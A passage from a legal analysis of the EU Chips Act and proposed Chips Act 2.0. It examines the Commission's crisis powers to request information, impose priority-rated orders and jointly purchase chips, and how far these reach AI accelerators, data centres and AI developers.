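The request may cover production capabilities, production capacities and "current primary disruptions". Capability means the types of product a facility can make, and capacity means its maximum output. A packaging plant might have to disclose that it can mount high-bandwidth memory beside a processor, that it could do this for 20,000 accelerators a month, and that it is short of a particular material.

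Recital 64 of the Chips Act gives further examples of what the Commission could ask a company about: its usual and current stocks and delivery times, the output it expects from each EU plant over the next three months, and why a plant has spare capacity. The question about stocks can extend to plants outside the EU that the company operates, hires or buys from. This may be the most useful item for AI chips, since the leading accelerators are made in Asia.

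The Commission may ask only for information it needs to understand the crisis or prepare a response. It must also consider the company's costs and legitimate aims. It may not demand information whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security interests, such as the output of a production line for missile guidance chips. The Act does not specify who decides whether this exception applies. Because the exception protects the interests of states, a company that wanted to rely on it would probably need its government's support.

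Article 25 also requires a company established in the EU to tell the Commission if a non-EU country asks about its "semiconductor activities", in time for the Commission to request similar information. Suppose US export-control officials ask a European cloud company who has been renting its accelerators. A cautious company might report this, although it is doubtful whether renting out chips counts as a semiconductor activity. The Commission would then know about the US request, but it could demand the same information only if its own request met the other conditions of Article 25.

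It is unclear whether this duty applies outside a crisis. The paragraph does not mention the crisis stage, but its purpose is to prompt a request that the Commission can make only during that stage.

### Which companies have to answer?

Article 25 covers companies operating along the semiconductor supply chain, and according to recital 64 they must be established in the EU. Chips Act 2.0 would keep the supply-chain test during a crisis and add earlier requests to companies in the wider value chain. Neither text mentions AI companies in these provisions, so the answers below come from applying the definitions:

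| Company | Chips Act, during a crisis | Chips Act 2.0, before a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of chipmaking equipment | Yes | Yes |
| EU subsidiary of an accelerator designer | Yes, if it does design work | Yes |
| Server maker | No | Yes |
| Data-centre operator | No | Arguable |
| AI developer that rents computing time | No | Probably not |

Makers of chip manufacturing equipment are clearly covered, because the definition of the supply chain includes that equipment. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, could have to disclose how many of these machines it can build.

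Design and related software development are also part of the supply chain, so a subsidiary whose engineers work on accelerators is covered. A sales office is a harder case, because selling finished chips is not part of producing them. EU competition law normally treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. Under that approach, a chip designer's sales office would count as part of the designer and might have to answer, but the Chips Act does not define "undertaking". A designer without a factory has little production capacity of its own to report, but the Commission could still ask about the designer's stocks at the plants it hires abroad.

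Server makers build chips into end products, which puts them in the value chain but outside the supply chain. The Commission can invite them to provide information, but it cannot fine them for refusing.

A data-centre operator usually buys finished servers, so it is outside the supply chain too. Its place in the value chain is less certain. The definition runs from a chip's conception "to its end use", which could include running it in a data centre, but the listed activities do not include running the finished product. In recital 79 of its 2026 proposal, the European Commission named data centres and the car industry as sectors where chips make up much of the final product's value. That supports treating a data centre as an end product that incorporates chips, and therefore as part of the value chain.

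An AI developer that rents computing time is one step further from the chip supply chain. But some companies have several roles. Google, for example, designs accelerators, runs data centres and trains models. If its EU operations take part in the design work, the Commission could request information from it, but only about chip production.

### Could the Commission ask who is training which model?

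The worried government in the first section would want to know where the company keeps its 50,000 installed accelerators, what it is training on them and who else has a similar number. The Commission could not demand this information under Article 25.

An AI developer that only uses chips does not have to reply. One that also designs them does, but the Commission can ask only about the capability and capacity to produce chips and about disruptions in producing them, which does not cover training runs. The Commission would also have to show that it needed the information to deal with the shortage. Dealing with a shortage requires knowing how many chips are missing and why, and the contents of a model do not help with that.

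Questions about customers come closer to the limit of what the Commission may ask. Suppose hospitals cannot obtain memory chips, and the Commission asks a memory manufacturer how much of its next quarter's output it has promised to AI data centres. The answer would help explain the bottleneck, so asking for a breakdown by sector would probably be lawful. Asking for a list of named AI companies with the size of each order would be harder to justify, because Article 25 limits a request to the minimum necessary.

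The Commission might later need customers' names, for example to work out which deliveries an emergency measure would delay. Even then, it would see an AI company's orders with one producer, not the machines the company had installed.

Figures without names could still help estimate the growth of AI compute. If every plant that packages a certain accelerator reported its capacity, the total would be an upper limit on how many could reach the market. The Commission would rarely get figures from every plant, since many belong to companies not established in the EU. It would also face limits on how it could use the figures.

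### What may officials do with the answers?

Under Article 32, officials may use information collected under the Act only for the Act's purposes. Those purposes, set out in Article 1, are economic and do not include the safety of AI models.

If an official reading the answers notices that one AI company's orders have tripled, the official can use this to manage the shortage but cannot pass it to colleagues who supervise AI models so that they can open a case. The same limit applies to a national authority that has obtained the answers from a plant on its territory. But officials will remember what they have read, and could request the same facts again under a law that allows it, such as AI legislation that requires companies to provide information.

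Professional secrecy also covers the answers, so officials, Board members, observers and outside experts must protect trade secrets and other sensitive business information. The Commission and member states may share the information with a non-EU government only under a confidentiality agreement, after notifying the Board, and in aggregated form that does not reveal any one company's situation. They could not, for example, use this provision to give American officials a particular company's inventory figures.

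Article 50 of Chips Act 2.0 would keep the limit on purposes and the rule on foreign governments. Non-confidential information would also go to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and to national statistical authorities. The European Commission included the new pre-crisis requests in the list of information covered by professional secrecy but left out disruption reports from the proposed supply-chain platform, probably by oversight. A general duty to protect trade secrets would still apply to those reports.

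### What happens if a company refuses?

The Commission may fine a company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or misses the deadline, if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Article 33 sets these ceilings:

- €300,000 for a poor or late answer;
- €150,000 for failing to report a foreign government's request;
- €50,000 in either case if the company is a small or medium-sized enterprise.

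These are small sums for the companies that matter most to AI. Take a hypothetical chip company with an annual turnover of €60 billion. The highest fine would be 0.0005% of that:

€300,000 ÷ €60,000,000,000 = 0.000005

The company earns that much in under three minutes. For a small company with a turnover of €50 million, the lower ceiling of €50,000 is 0.1% of turnover, a share 200 times as large.

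Article 33 sets no daily penalty for a company that keeps withholding an answer, whereas refusing a priority-rated order can cost a share of daily turnover for every working day. Neither Article 25 nor the chapter on penalties lets inspectors search a company's offices. A company that wanted badly enough to keep its production figures secret could therefore treat the fine as a business expense. Most large companies would probably still answer, because openly defying the Commission would damage a relationship they need for subsidies and merger approvals.

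The company can avoid a fine if it had sufficient reasons for not supplying the information. It can see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material and internal documents, and gets at least 14 days to respond to the preliminary findings. It can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has two years from the offence to impose a fine, so a penalty could arrive long after the shortage has ended.

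Article 51 of Chips Act 2.0 would leave all three ceilings unchanged, and apply the €300,000 limit to pre-crisis requests as well.

### Requests before a crisis

Article 38 of Chips Act 2.0 would let the Commission send binding requests for information after an alert and an extraordinary meeting of the Board, without needing a Council vote. In another dispute like the one over Nexperia, the Commission could demand the supply data it lacked in 2025.

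The new power would be broader than Article 25 in two ways that matter for AI. First, it would cover companies in the chip value chain that offer products or services in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission could send questions directly to South Korean memory manufacturers or a Taiwanese foundry, but it would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

Second, Article 38 allows questions about more than production, provided they are necessary and proportionate for assessing "the risk of serious disruption in the supply of semiconductors". Large orders help to predict a shortage, so the Commission could ask a server maker how many accelerators it plans to buy next year. If data-centre operators count as part of the value chain, it could ask them too, and might then learn about the 50,000 accelerators that the company in the example has on order. It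 would have much less reason to ask about the 50,000 already installed, since these no longer add to demand. It still could not ask what the company was training.

Some protections would be weaker. Article 38 has no exception for national security or for companies with sufficient reasons not to answer, though both exceptions would remain for crisis requests under Article 41. Governments could presumably still rely on the EU treaties, which let them withhold information when disclosure would harm their essential security interests.

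The proposal also contradicts itself on when the European Commission could request information. In the fundamental rights section of the explanatory memorandum, the Commission wrote that it could do so only after the crisis stage was activated. But Article 38 allows requests before then, and the Commission describes such preventive requests elsewhere in the memorandum. The Commission relied on this restriction to justify interfering with companies' freedom to conduct a business, so Parliament and the Council will need a better justification if they keep Article 38.

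Article 51 has a smaller error. It sets a fine for breaching a duty to report foreign requests and cites Article 38(8) as the source of that duty, but Article 38(8) deals only with confidentiality. The duty is in Article 41(7), which would be stricter than today's rule. An EU company would have to give the Commission the information it had supplied to the foreign government, not just report the request.

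The Commission estimates that a large company would spend up to ten working days on each request, at a cost of about €2,783. If every company in scope had to answer, the total would be up to €1.34 million. That is small compared with the cost of a stopped production line, but the estimate leaves out the harm from revealing business secrets, which may worry companies more.

### The supply-chain platform

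Companies could avoid individual pre-crisis requests by joining a new Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform. Under Article 34, the platform would collect data from its members and build a "digital twin", a computer model of the supply chain. It would test the chain against simulated disruptions, warn members of risks and report current or expected disruptions to the Commission. The Commission expects to spend about €70 million setting up and running the platform, and wants it to pay for itself in the medium term.

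Members would see only their own data and anonymous, aggregated reports. Competition law is one reason, since rival manufacturers could use each other's capacity figures to coordinate prices or output. The platform's legal representative could answer requests only from the Commission, unless EU or national law required it to answer others.

According to Freshfields, membership would be compulsory for European semiconductor technology initiatives and for strategic projects that are production facilities. Other companies could choose to join, but Article 34 admits only "domestic undertakings". These include companies from countries that have a free-trade agreement or a semiconductor partnership with the EU, or that have signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. Companies from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan could therefore join. China has not signed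 the procurement agreement, so Nexperia, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Wingtech, would probably have to stay outside and answer the Commission directly.

After an alert, the Commission could send questions to the platform but not to its individual members. The Commission defended this exemption as a reward for companies that already share data, and companies do need a reason to join. But recital 95 refers to "actively participating", while Article 38 requires only participation, and neither sets a standard for how much data a member must provide. An accelerator designer could join, submit very little data and avoid direct questions when the Commission most needed answers. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by exempting only members that provide complete and recent data.

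The exemption would end once the Council activated the crisis stage, because Article 41 covers "all undertakings" in the supply chain. But it returns to the narrower supply-chain test, so it would not reach server makers, even though they had to answer the Commission's questions before the crisis. The Commission might still be able to question them under Article 38, which has no rule that it stops applying when a crisis begins.

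## Who can be ordered to fill whose chip orders first?

Article 26 of the Chips Act limits both which producers must obey a priority-rated order and which companies may benefit from one. For example, if a maker of hospital scanners cannot get control chips during a crisis, the Commission can require a foundry to fill the maker's order first only if the foundry is subject to priority-rated orders, the chips are crisis-relevant products, and the maker qualifies as a beneficiary.

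### Which producers have to obey?

The duty falls mainly on integrated production facilities and open EU foundries, whose owners applied for that status. To qualify, a plant must have a process or product that the EU does not yet have, and an open EU foundry must also offer capacity to unrelated customers. The Commission decides within six months of receiving a complete application, and the status lasts for the project's predicted lifetime.

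In return, the owner gets faster permits and preferential access to the EU's pilot lines. The Act also declares the plant to be in the public interest, which helps a government justify subsidies. If the Commission withdraws the status, for instance because the application contained false information, the owner loses these advantages but must still take priority-rated orders for as long as the status would have lasted. An owner therefore cannot escape the duty by breaking the conditions shortly before a crisis.

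The status covers only the recognised plant, so if a company runs an older factory beside it, the status gives the Commission no power over the older factory's orders.

A company without either status may have accepted the duty to take priority orders as a condition of public support. Recital 65 refers to support that helps a manufacturer increase its production capacity, so an ordinary research grant would probably not be enough. The Commission has approved state aid for first-of-a-kind chip plants in more than 20 decisions, covering over €33 billion of public and private investment, according to the Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. Whether a particular company has to take priority orders depends on the terms of its support.

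A chip company established in the EU can become subject to Article 26 without having agreed to anything if a non-EU government obliges it to put certain orders first, as the United States can under its own system of rated orders. The company must tell the Commission, which may then impose a priority order of its own if the foreign order significantly affects critical sectors. Failing to report the foreign order carries the same fines as failing to report a foreign request for information.

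A company could receive conflicting orders from the Commission and a foreign government. Under EU law, the Commission's order takes precedence over obligations in private and public law, but the foreign government is unlikely to accept that. The Act tries to prevent such conflicts at recognised plants. Applicants for recognition must give an assurance that no foreign public-service obligation will undermine their ability to fill the Commission's orders, and must report any that arises later.

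All other producers are free to refuse. They include older European factories whose owners never accepted the duty, and the plants in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the world's accelerators and high-bandwidth memory.

### Do any of these plants make AI chips?

The table lists four large plants that European governments are subsidising. These are likely the plants that received the status in October 2025, but the table is not an official register.

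| Operator and place | Technology | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC, a joint venture of TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, in Dresden | 28/22 and 16/12 nanometres | Chips for cars and industry, made for outside customers |
| Infineon, in Dresden | Power and mixed-signal processes | Power chips and chips that link analogue and digital circuits |
| STMicroelectronics, in Catania | Silicon carbide | Power devices, especially for electric cars |
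| ams-Osram, in Premstätten, Austria | Specialised sensor processes | Optical and other sensors |

None of these plants is meant to make AI accelerators. ESMC has the most advanced process of the four, but it is 12-nanometre technology, which TSMC was already using to make Nvidia's V100 accelerator in 2017. An AI developer would gain little from new chips of that generation.

Some of the plants' other products go into AI servers. Power chips, for example, convert electricity to the low voltages that processors need. If the Commission ordered Infineon to make power chips for medical equipment first, a server maker might receive its own power chips late and could then be unable to finish a machine even though the accelerators had arrived.

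Giving the status to other European plants would hardly change the answer. The European Commission describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) puts Europe's share of leading-edge manufacturing at zero. That figure depends on how "leading-edge" is defined, since Intel makes processors with a fairly advanced process in Leixlip, Ireland. However, that plant does not supply the leading AI accelerators.

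The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) describe a planned European plant for such chips, which would combine leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging, partly to meet demand from AI and cloud companies. The Commission suggests that pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. The plant would have to take priority-rated orders as a strategic project under Chips Act 2.0. It would be the first in Europe where such an order could directly change an accelerator buyer's place in the queue.

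### What counts as a crisis-relevant product?

The Commission can give priority only to "crisis-relevant products", whose definition in Article 2(21) is garbled. It refers to things used to make "devices used by critical sectors required to produce semiconductors or intermediate products". Read literally, it would cover parts for chipmaking devices but not parts for hospital scanners, which legislators cannot have intended.

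The Commission's redraft in Chips Act 2.0 makes the meaning clearer by dividing the products into three categories:

- semiconductors or chips that critical sectors use directly, or that manufacturers need for devices used by critical sectors;
- intermediate products required to make chips;
- raw and processed materials required to make chips or intermediate products.

In both texts, the crisis must affect the product, and a critical sector must need it for its crucial functions.

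An accelerator can meet this definition because it is a semiconductor and a telecom network or a military system may depend on it. A data-centre operator would find it harder to show that accelerators for training a new AI model are relevant to a crucial function of digital infrastructure, since its existing services could continue without them. The same type of accelerator might therefore qualify if it replaces a failed part in a hospital's computer system, but not if it expands a training cluster.

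A plant that makes chipmaking equipment, or key components for it, can become an integrated production facility and take on the duty to fill priority-rated orders. But the definition of crisis-relevant products does not mention equipment, so the plant may make nothing that the Commission can order.

The Act does not define "intermediate product", but its wording suggests that the term excludes lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers. Recital 48 lists manufacturing equipment separately from raw materials and intermediate products. An intermediate product also normally becomes part of the final product, as a processed wafer becomes a chip, while a lithography machine stays in the factory. The Commission could still argue that the term covers these machines, because the duty would otherwise be almost meaningless for equipment plants.

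On the better reading, the Commission cannot use a priority-rated order to get a chip factory a lithography machine ahead of other buyers. It could still order semiconductors or materials from an equipment plant that makes them. The Commission did not add equipment when it rewrote the definition for Chips Act 2.0.

### Whose orders can go first?

The company whose order goes first must be either a "user of semiconductors" from a critical sector or a supplier to critical sectors, and its activities must be disrupted or at risk of disruption. The Act defines a user of semiconductors as a company that produces products containing them, so a hospital that only buys finished scanners does not fit the definition. The company that makes the scanners fits the definition, or can qualify as a supplier to the health sector.

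The annex of Directive (EU) 2022/2557 includes data-centre and cloud providers in the digital infrastructure sector. It takes its definition of data-centre services from NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, whose recitals exclude data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. An AI developer that trains models in its own private data centre may therefore fall outside the critical sector.

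Nothing in Article 26 deals specifically with AI companies, so the following assessments apply its general wording:

| Company | Could it be the beneficiary? |
|---|---|
| Server maker that supplies a cloud company | Yes |
| Cloud company that builds its own servers | Probably |
| Cloud company that buys finished servers | Doubtful, unless it counts as a supplier to other critical sectors |
| AI developer that only rents computing time | No |

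It is doubtful whether a cloud company that buys finished servers qualifies as a beneficiary. It belongs to a critical sector but makes nothing containing chips. It could argue that it supplies other critical sectors, because banks and hospitals depend on its services and Article 26 does not require a supplier to deliver physical goods. Recital 65 also supports the company's case by referring more broadly to "entities from critical sectors". But a recital cannot override the article, and the Commission would avoid the dispute by naming the server maker as the beneficiary.

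This would make little practical difference to the cloud company, which needs complete servers more than loose chips. The server maker could receive the priority chips, build the servers and deliver them. The Commission would still have to limit the order to chips that critical sectors need.

A beneficiary must also have taken appropriate steps to reduce its own risk and still have been unable to avoid the shortage, and the Commission may ask for evidence. Recital 65 mentions procurement practices and the use of existing stocks. If the scanner maker had relied on a single supplier and kept no reserve, another customer could object that it did not qualify for priority. The rule discourages companies from relying on the Commission instead of preparing for shortages, but it could leave hospitals without equipment because their supplier planned badly.

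### How does the Commission issue an order?

Priority-rated orders are a last resort. The Act does not list what the Commission must try first, but the Commission would need to explain why stocks, other suppliers or a voluntary agreement could not solve the problem. It must also limit the measure to critical sectors that the crisis is disrupting or threatening to disrupt.

Before deciding, the Commission must consult the European Semiconductor Board and let the producer comment on the order's feasibility and details. The producer might explain, for example, that it can make the chip but needs another month to prepare the production line.

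Article 26 prevents the Commission from issuing the order in two situations:

- The producer could not fill the order even by giving it priority, because it lacks the capability or capacity, or for technical reasons.
- Acceptance would place an unreasonable economic burden on the producer and cause it particular hardship, including substantial risks to business continuity.

The second exception requires both an unreasonable burden and particular hardship. A foundry could not claim it only because it would earn less from the scanner maker than from a car company. A young foundry that might lose its only large customer would have a better case.

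The decision must state its legal basis and a deadline for filling the order and, where applicable, the product, the quantity and the penalties for noncompliance. A producer that believes an exception applies can challenge the decision in the EU courts. A challenge does not automatically suspend the order, so the producer would normally have to comply unless the court granted interim relief.

The price must be "fair and reasonable". Recital 65 suggests using average market prices over recent years, with reasons for any increase, such as inflation or higher energy costs. In a boom, that average could be far below the market price. Suppose a control chip cost €2 on average in recent years and sells for €5 during the crisis. If the scanner maker orders a million chips at the average price, the foundry receives €3 million less than it could on the open market. The Commission might set a higher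 price to reflect rising costs, but the Act does not guarantee the producer the crisis price.

Time may be a bigger constraint than price. Chipmaking takes months, and a priority-rated order lapses when the crisis stage ends. If the Commission needed two months to reach a decision and the plant needed six to change its production, only four months would remain in a twelve-month crisis stage. An order can be filled fastest if the plant already makes the required chip and only has to move that order ahead of others.

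### What happens to the customers who wait?

The Commission chooses which orders get priority, but Article 26 does not tell it to choose which other orders are delayed. Suppose a fully booked foundry that can process 10,000 wafers a month receives a priority order for 1,000, so it must free up 10% of a month's output. It could delay one large customer or spread the delay over many, and it would probably protect the customers it most wants to keep. An AI company with a valuable long-term contract might face no delay, while a small electronics company waits.

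The producer is exempt from liability only for breaches of contract that are necessary to comply with a priority order. If the order unavoidably delays a customer by three weeks and the producer's careless planning adds another four, the customer can still claim damages for the additional four weeks. The producer also remains liable for defective products.

A customer whose order is delayed by a priority-rated order bears the loss, and the Act provides no compensation. Paying in advance does not protect the customer's place in the queue, although the customer may have other rights under the contract, such as a right to cancel. Under Recital 70, producers should anticipate priority-rated orders in their contracts. Freshfields recommends clauses on force majeure, hardship and regulatory intervention, and advises customers to secure rights to information if a supplier receives a priority-rated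 order.

The exemption is less certain when foreign law governs the contract. A court in the EU would have to respect it, but an arbitral tribunal deciding a dispute under New York law might not treat a Commission order as a complete defence. A foundry with large American customers would want an explicit clause about EU priority orders in its contracts.

### What does disobedience cost?

The Commission may impose a periodic penalty, which grows with each working day of disobedience, on a producer that intentionally or through gross negligence fails to give an order priority. The ceiling is 1.5% of current daily turnover, or 0.5% for a small or medium-sized enterprise. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the calculation is:

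€10,000,000,000 ÷ 365 × 0.015 ≈ €411,000 per working day

In the earlier example, the foundry would lose €3 million by selling the control chips at the average price. If its owner had a turnover of €10 billion, the penalties for disobeying could exceed that loss after eight working days. Over a year of 250 working days, they could reach about €103 million, or roughly 1% of annual turnover. By contrast, the fine for a bad answer to an information request is capped at €300,000.

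The ceiling depends partly on terms that the Act leaves undefined. If officials divided annual turnover by 250 working days instead of 365 calendar days, the ceiling in the example would rise to €600,000 a day. It also depends on whose turnover counts. If only its own turnover counted, a joint venture with a single plant and €1 billion in annual turnover would face at most about €41,000 a day, based on 365 days, even if its parent companies earned many times as much.

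The Commission must consider how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and whether the company has partly complied. It may reduce the final amount once the company obeys. The Court of Justice can review the penalty as it can a fine, but the Commission has three years from the end of the breach to impose it, instead of two.

These penalties should give most companies a reason to comply. A producer might still prefer to accept the penalty if its AI customers pay enough for speed. Even then, the exemption from contractual liability would not cover delays that the priority order did not cause.

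### The missing rulebook

Article 26(8) requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a more detailed legal act that sets out the practical arrangements for priority-rated orders. The Chips Act sets no deadline for this, and the Commission had still not done it by June 2026, almost three years after the Chips Act took effect.

According to recital 68, these rules should include one mechanism to take account of a producer's existing orders and another to prevent priority orders from exceeding the volume needed. They could also specify how the scanner maker applies for priority, how much evidence it must provide, and what happens when two beneficiaries need the same production line, none of which Article 26 covers.

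It is uncertain whether the Commission could issue a valid order without the implementing act. Article 26 does not make the power conditional on the act, and an individual decision can specify the producer, product, quantity and deadline. But a producer could argue that legislators required the act as a safeguard, since the Commission "shall" adopt it, and that the Commission should not benefit from its own delay. That argument is serious, especially if the order displaced many existing customers.

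It would be safer for the Commission to adopt the rules before a crisis. It would need to put a draft to a committee of national officials under the examination procedure, and doing this during a crisis would cause delay when companies and officials have the least time to spare.

### What would Chips Act 2.0 change?

Article 42 of the Commission's proposal would keep the basic mechanism, including the tests for beneficiaries, the last-resort rule, the hearing, the two exceptions, the precedence over contracts and the penalty rates. The important change is who would have to obey the orders.

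The duty would apply to European semiconductor technology initiatives and strategic projects, and to companies that accepted it in return for public support. A technology initiative could be a chip plant, a facility for equipment, materials, circuit boards or packaging substrates, or a chip-design activity. Freshfields expects the wider range of companies covered to be among the most debated parts of the proposal.

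The proposal would extend the duty to accept priority-rated orders to more companies, but the Commission could order only chips and the intermediate products needed to make them. A plant that makes packaging substrates, the base layers on which chips are mounted, could receive such an order because chipmakers need its output. A plant that assembles servers could also obtain the new status, and the duty that comes with it, since the proposal covers the system integration of semiconductor-based products. However, the Commission could not order finished servers from it, because they are neither chips nor intermediate products.

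The European Commission's text is inconsistent about which strategic projects must accept priority-rated orders. Article 42(1) covers all of them. Recital 101 mentions only the technology initiatives, and recital 104 can be read as covering strategic projects only if they accepted the duty when they received public support. The article would normally prevail over the recitals, but companies considering an application need to know which version legislators intend.

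Several wrong cross-references also need correction. Article 51(4) sets out how to calculate the penalty for breaching an obligation under Article 43, but that article deals with common purchasing and imposes no duty to fill orders. Article 18(9) also wrongly cites Article 43 when describing the duty that continues after a strategic project loses its status. Article 42(8) refers to an implementing act but cites a paragraph on a different kind of legislation. These are probably drafting errors, but a company facing a large penalty would have good reason to exploit them.

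Plants that already hold a status would remain under the 2023 Act for as long as their duty lasts, so two sets of rules would operate side by side, perhaps for decades. The transition rule leaves unclear whether a Council decision under the new law would also activate the old powers over those plants. The Council could avoid a dispute by citing both laws in its decision, or legislators could settle the question in the final text.

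### Were the reports of new emergency powers right?

News reports on 28 May 2026, six days before the Commission published its proposal, suggested a larger change. ScienceToStartup's *Doc* (2026), a news aggregator entry, lists the original report as a *Financial Times* article by Barbara Moens. The article's headline described a plan for emergency powers that included forcing chipmakers to override contracts. Asia Business Daily's *EU Pushes for 'Chips Act 2.0' to Strengthen Supply Chain Control* repeated the story, citing the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, and described the power over contracts as under review.

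Article 26(1) of the 2023 Act already gives priority-rated orders precedence over other obligations, including contracts, and the proposal uses almost identical words. The fine of up to €300,000 that Asia Business Daily also reported is in the 2023 Act too. The proposal's change to priority orders is that more companies might receive them.

Euronews (2026) was more accurate, reporting that the Commission could request priority orders from publicly subsidised factories. But it left out that a technology initiative or strategic project would have to prioritise such orders because of its status, whether or not it received a subsidy. "Request" also understates an instruction backed by daily penalties. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip-industry association, later described the proposal as introducing additional measures for risk mitigation and crisis response. That is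 accurate for the law as a whole, but a manufacturer would learn little from it about what has changed in Article 42.

### Why does industry object?

Companies raised practical objections before the first Act became law. *Chapter IV Pillar Three*, part of a position paper on behalf of German industry, argued that switching production is technically very demanding and hardly possible in less than six months. Most chips are also customised, so a foundry cannot send a batch designed for a car company to a scanner maker, which may need a different circuit, specification and safety certificate.

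The final Act partly addresses this objection. The producer can explain the difficulties at the hearing, and the Commission must drop an order that the plant cannot fill. These safeguards protect the plant, but they do not get the scanner maker its chips. Priority will be most useful for standard products, or for customers whose designs the plant already knows.

The German paper also asked who would compensate companies for products they could not make and for capital losses. The legislators answered with the fair price and the exemption from contractual liability. Neither fully compensates a producer that gives up a more profitable order, and neither compensates the customer whose order is delayed. The European Parliament and Council maintained in recital 71 that the power respects the essence of the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property. A court might agree in general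 and still find a particular use of the power disproportionate if its costs were extreme.

Another objection is that giving priority to one critical sector can quickly worsen a shortage in another, according to the paper, and national needs may differ. If chips for hospital scanners displace chips for electricity grids, the Commission may help hospitals in one country at the expense of power companies in another. The Act requires the Commission to consult the Board and act proportionately, but does not rank health above energy or defence. Officials would have to compare the likely harm case by case, using the incomplete supply data described earlier.

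The German paper found the draft's definition of critical sectors so broad that it covered almost every company. The final Act has a closed list of thirteen sectors, and the Commission must restrict priority orders to sectors in actual difficulty. This is an improvement, although the list still covers a large part of the economy.

The paper also warned that unclear crisis interventions could make multinational companies less willing to invest in the EU. The risk is plausible, since a company can avoid the status and its duties by building elsewhere. But companies have kept accepting European subsidies for new plants, and four plants had the status by October 2025. Large subsidies may have outweighed an obligation that seemed unlikely to be invoked, so investors' response to the first priority-rated order would be a better test.

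## Could joint buying or required stockpiles divert accelerators?

Joint buying could take some accelerators off the market for a while, but no company has to sell to the Commission, and an AI company can bid higher. The stockpiles the Commission could require under Chips Act 2.0 would more likely leave data centres holding more chips.

### How common purchasing works

Under Article 27 of the European Union's Chips Act, the Commission can act as a central buyer for member states once the Council has activated the crisis stage. A purchase has five steps:

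1. At least two member states ask for it and give their reasons.
2. The Commission assesses whether the purchase would be useful, necessary and proportionate, taking the Board's views into account. It may refuse, but must explain why.
3. The Commission drafts an agreement for the participating states to sign. Any member state may join. The agreement sets out the Commission's mandate and who bears which liabilities, and can also cover prices, quantities, delivery times and opt-outs.
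4. The Commission runs the procurement under the EU's Financial Regulation, as it does for its own purchases. Representatives of the participating states help to prepare it.
5. The Commission signs the contracts on the states' behalf. The states then decide how to use the products and whether to resell them.

The worried government would need only one partner to make a request, compared with 14 allies to activate the crisis stage. But the crisis stage must be active first, so the lower threshold helps only if there is already a real shortage.

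The purchase must also serve critical sectors and address the disruptions that led to the crisis. Accelerators for a defence ministry's computers might qualify, but accelerators stockpiled to keep them from someone else would not.

Article 27 covers chips and materials, not finished machines, so many public buyers would find it awkward to use. A hospital, for example, has little use for loose memory chips. Its government would have to buy the chips and resell them to a scanner manufacturer, and selling them below the market price could raise questions under the EU's state-aid rules.

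### Sellers can say no

Freshfields describes common purchasing as a cooperative tool that is addressed to member states and affects companies only as potential contract partners. Article 27 does not require companies to sell, and the Act sets no fine for refusing the Commission, whereas a producer cannot refuse a priority-rated order.

Through common purchasing, the Commission could sign a contract with a chip designer in California or a memory manufacturer in South Korea, neither of which has to accept its priority-rated orders. Common purchasing is therefore the only one of the three crisis powers that could directly secure chips from factories outside the EU, provided that the seller agrees and its government allows the export.

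The Commission can also finance production or development in exchange for a "priority right to the result". Suppose it pays part of the cost of a new packaging line and receives first claim on 2,000 accelerators a month. An AI company that uses the same line gets what is left. Of all the forms of common purchasing, this comes closest to changing which customers are supplied first, and it works because the producer has agreed to it in advance.

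However, a new production line may take longer to build than the crisis stage lasts, and measures under Article 27 lapse when the stage ends. The Act does not specify what happens to a contract the Commission has already signed. The contract probably remains binding on its own terms, but the participating states would be wise to settle the point in their agreement.

### What would 100,000 accelerators cost?

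Prices vary with the model and the size of the order, so take €30,000 per accelerator as a round assumption:

100,000 × €30,000 = €3 billion

At €50,000 each, the bill would be €5 billion. Servers, networking and electricity would cost extra.

The Chips Act gives its research programme, the Chips for Europe Initiative, up to €3.3 billion for 2021 to 2027. Of this, €1.725 billion comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research budget, and €1.575 billion from the Digital Europe Programme. A single purchase at the lower price would equal about 91% of the €3.3 billion. The Commission could not use the initiative's money for such a purchase, and Article 27 provides no purchasing budget. The participating states would have to pay unless the EU budget contributed, which Article 27 allows.

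Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion, or roughly €70 billion, in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. That includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, but €3 billion is only about 4% of the total, or 16 days of spending. A group of governments could afford to buy 100,000 accelerators once, but it would struggle to keep bidding for a year against a company with that budget.

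### What would happen to the AI project's deliveries?

Suppose a chip designer ships 400,000 accelerators a month, has sold its entire output, and agrees to supply the Commission with 100,000 next month. If it delayed all its other customers equally, each would wait about a week longer.

Joint buying would probably not delay all customers equally. The company in the example has another 50,000 accelerators on order, and if its contract contains firm delivery dates, the designer may owe it damages for late delivery. Unlike the rules on priority-rated orders, Article 27 does not protect sellers from such claims. The designer would therefore have reason to fill the Commission's order with chips meant for customers with weaker contracts. A university's order might be delayed while the frontier AI project receives all its accelerators on time.

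To stop the project from buying any more accelerators from this designer, governments would have to buy its whole output:

400,000 × 12 × €30,000 = €144 billion a year

Even then, the project could buy from another designer or rent capacity from a cloud company. High prices would also encourage chipmakers to expand production. Outbidding a company works only while the buyer keeps paying, and only for the chips it buys. A ban on sales to the company would apply at any price and would not require the government to buy anything.

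The states are also free to resell their chips. If a government joined a purchase hoping to keep chips away from the project, another participant could still sell its share to the company behind it. The agreement could prohibit such sales, but the other governments would have to accept that condition.

### What the vaccine purchases showed

According to Freshfields, common purchasing follows the model of the EU's joint buying of COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 the Commission began negotiating with vaccine manufacturers on behalf of all member states. It paid part of the manufacturers' costs in advance in return for the right to buy a certain number of doses. By November 2021 it had signed contracts worth €71 billion for up to 4.6 billion doses.

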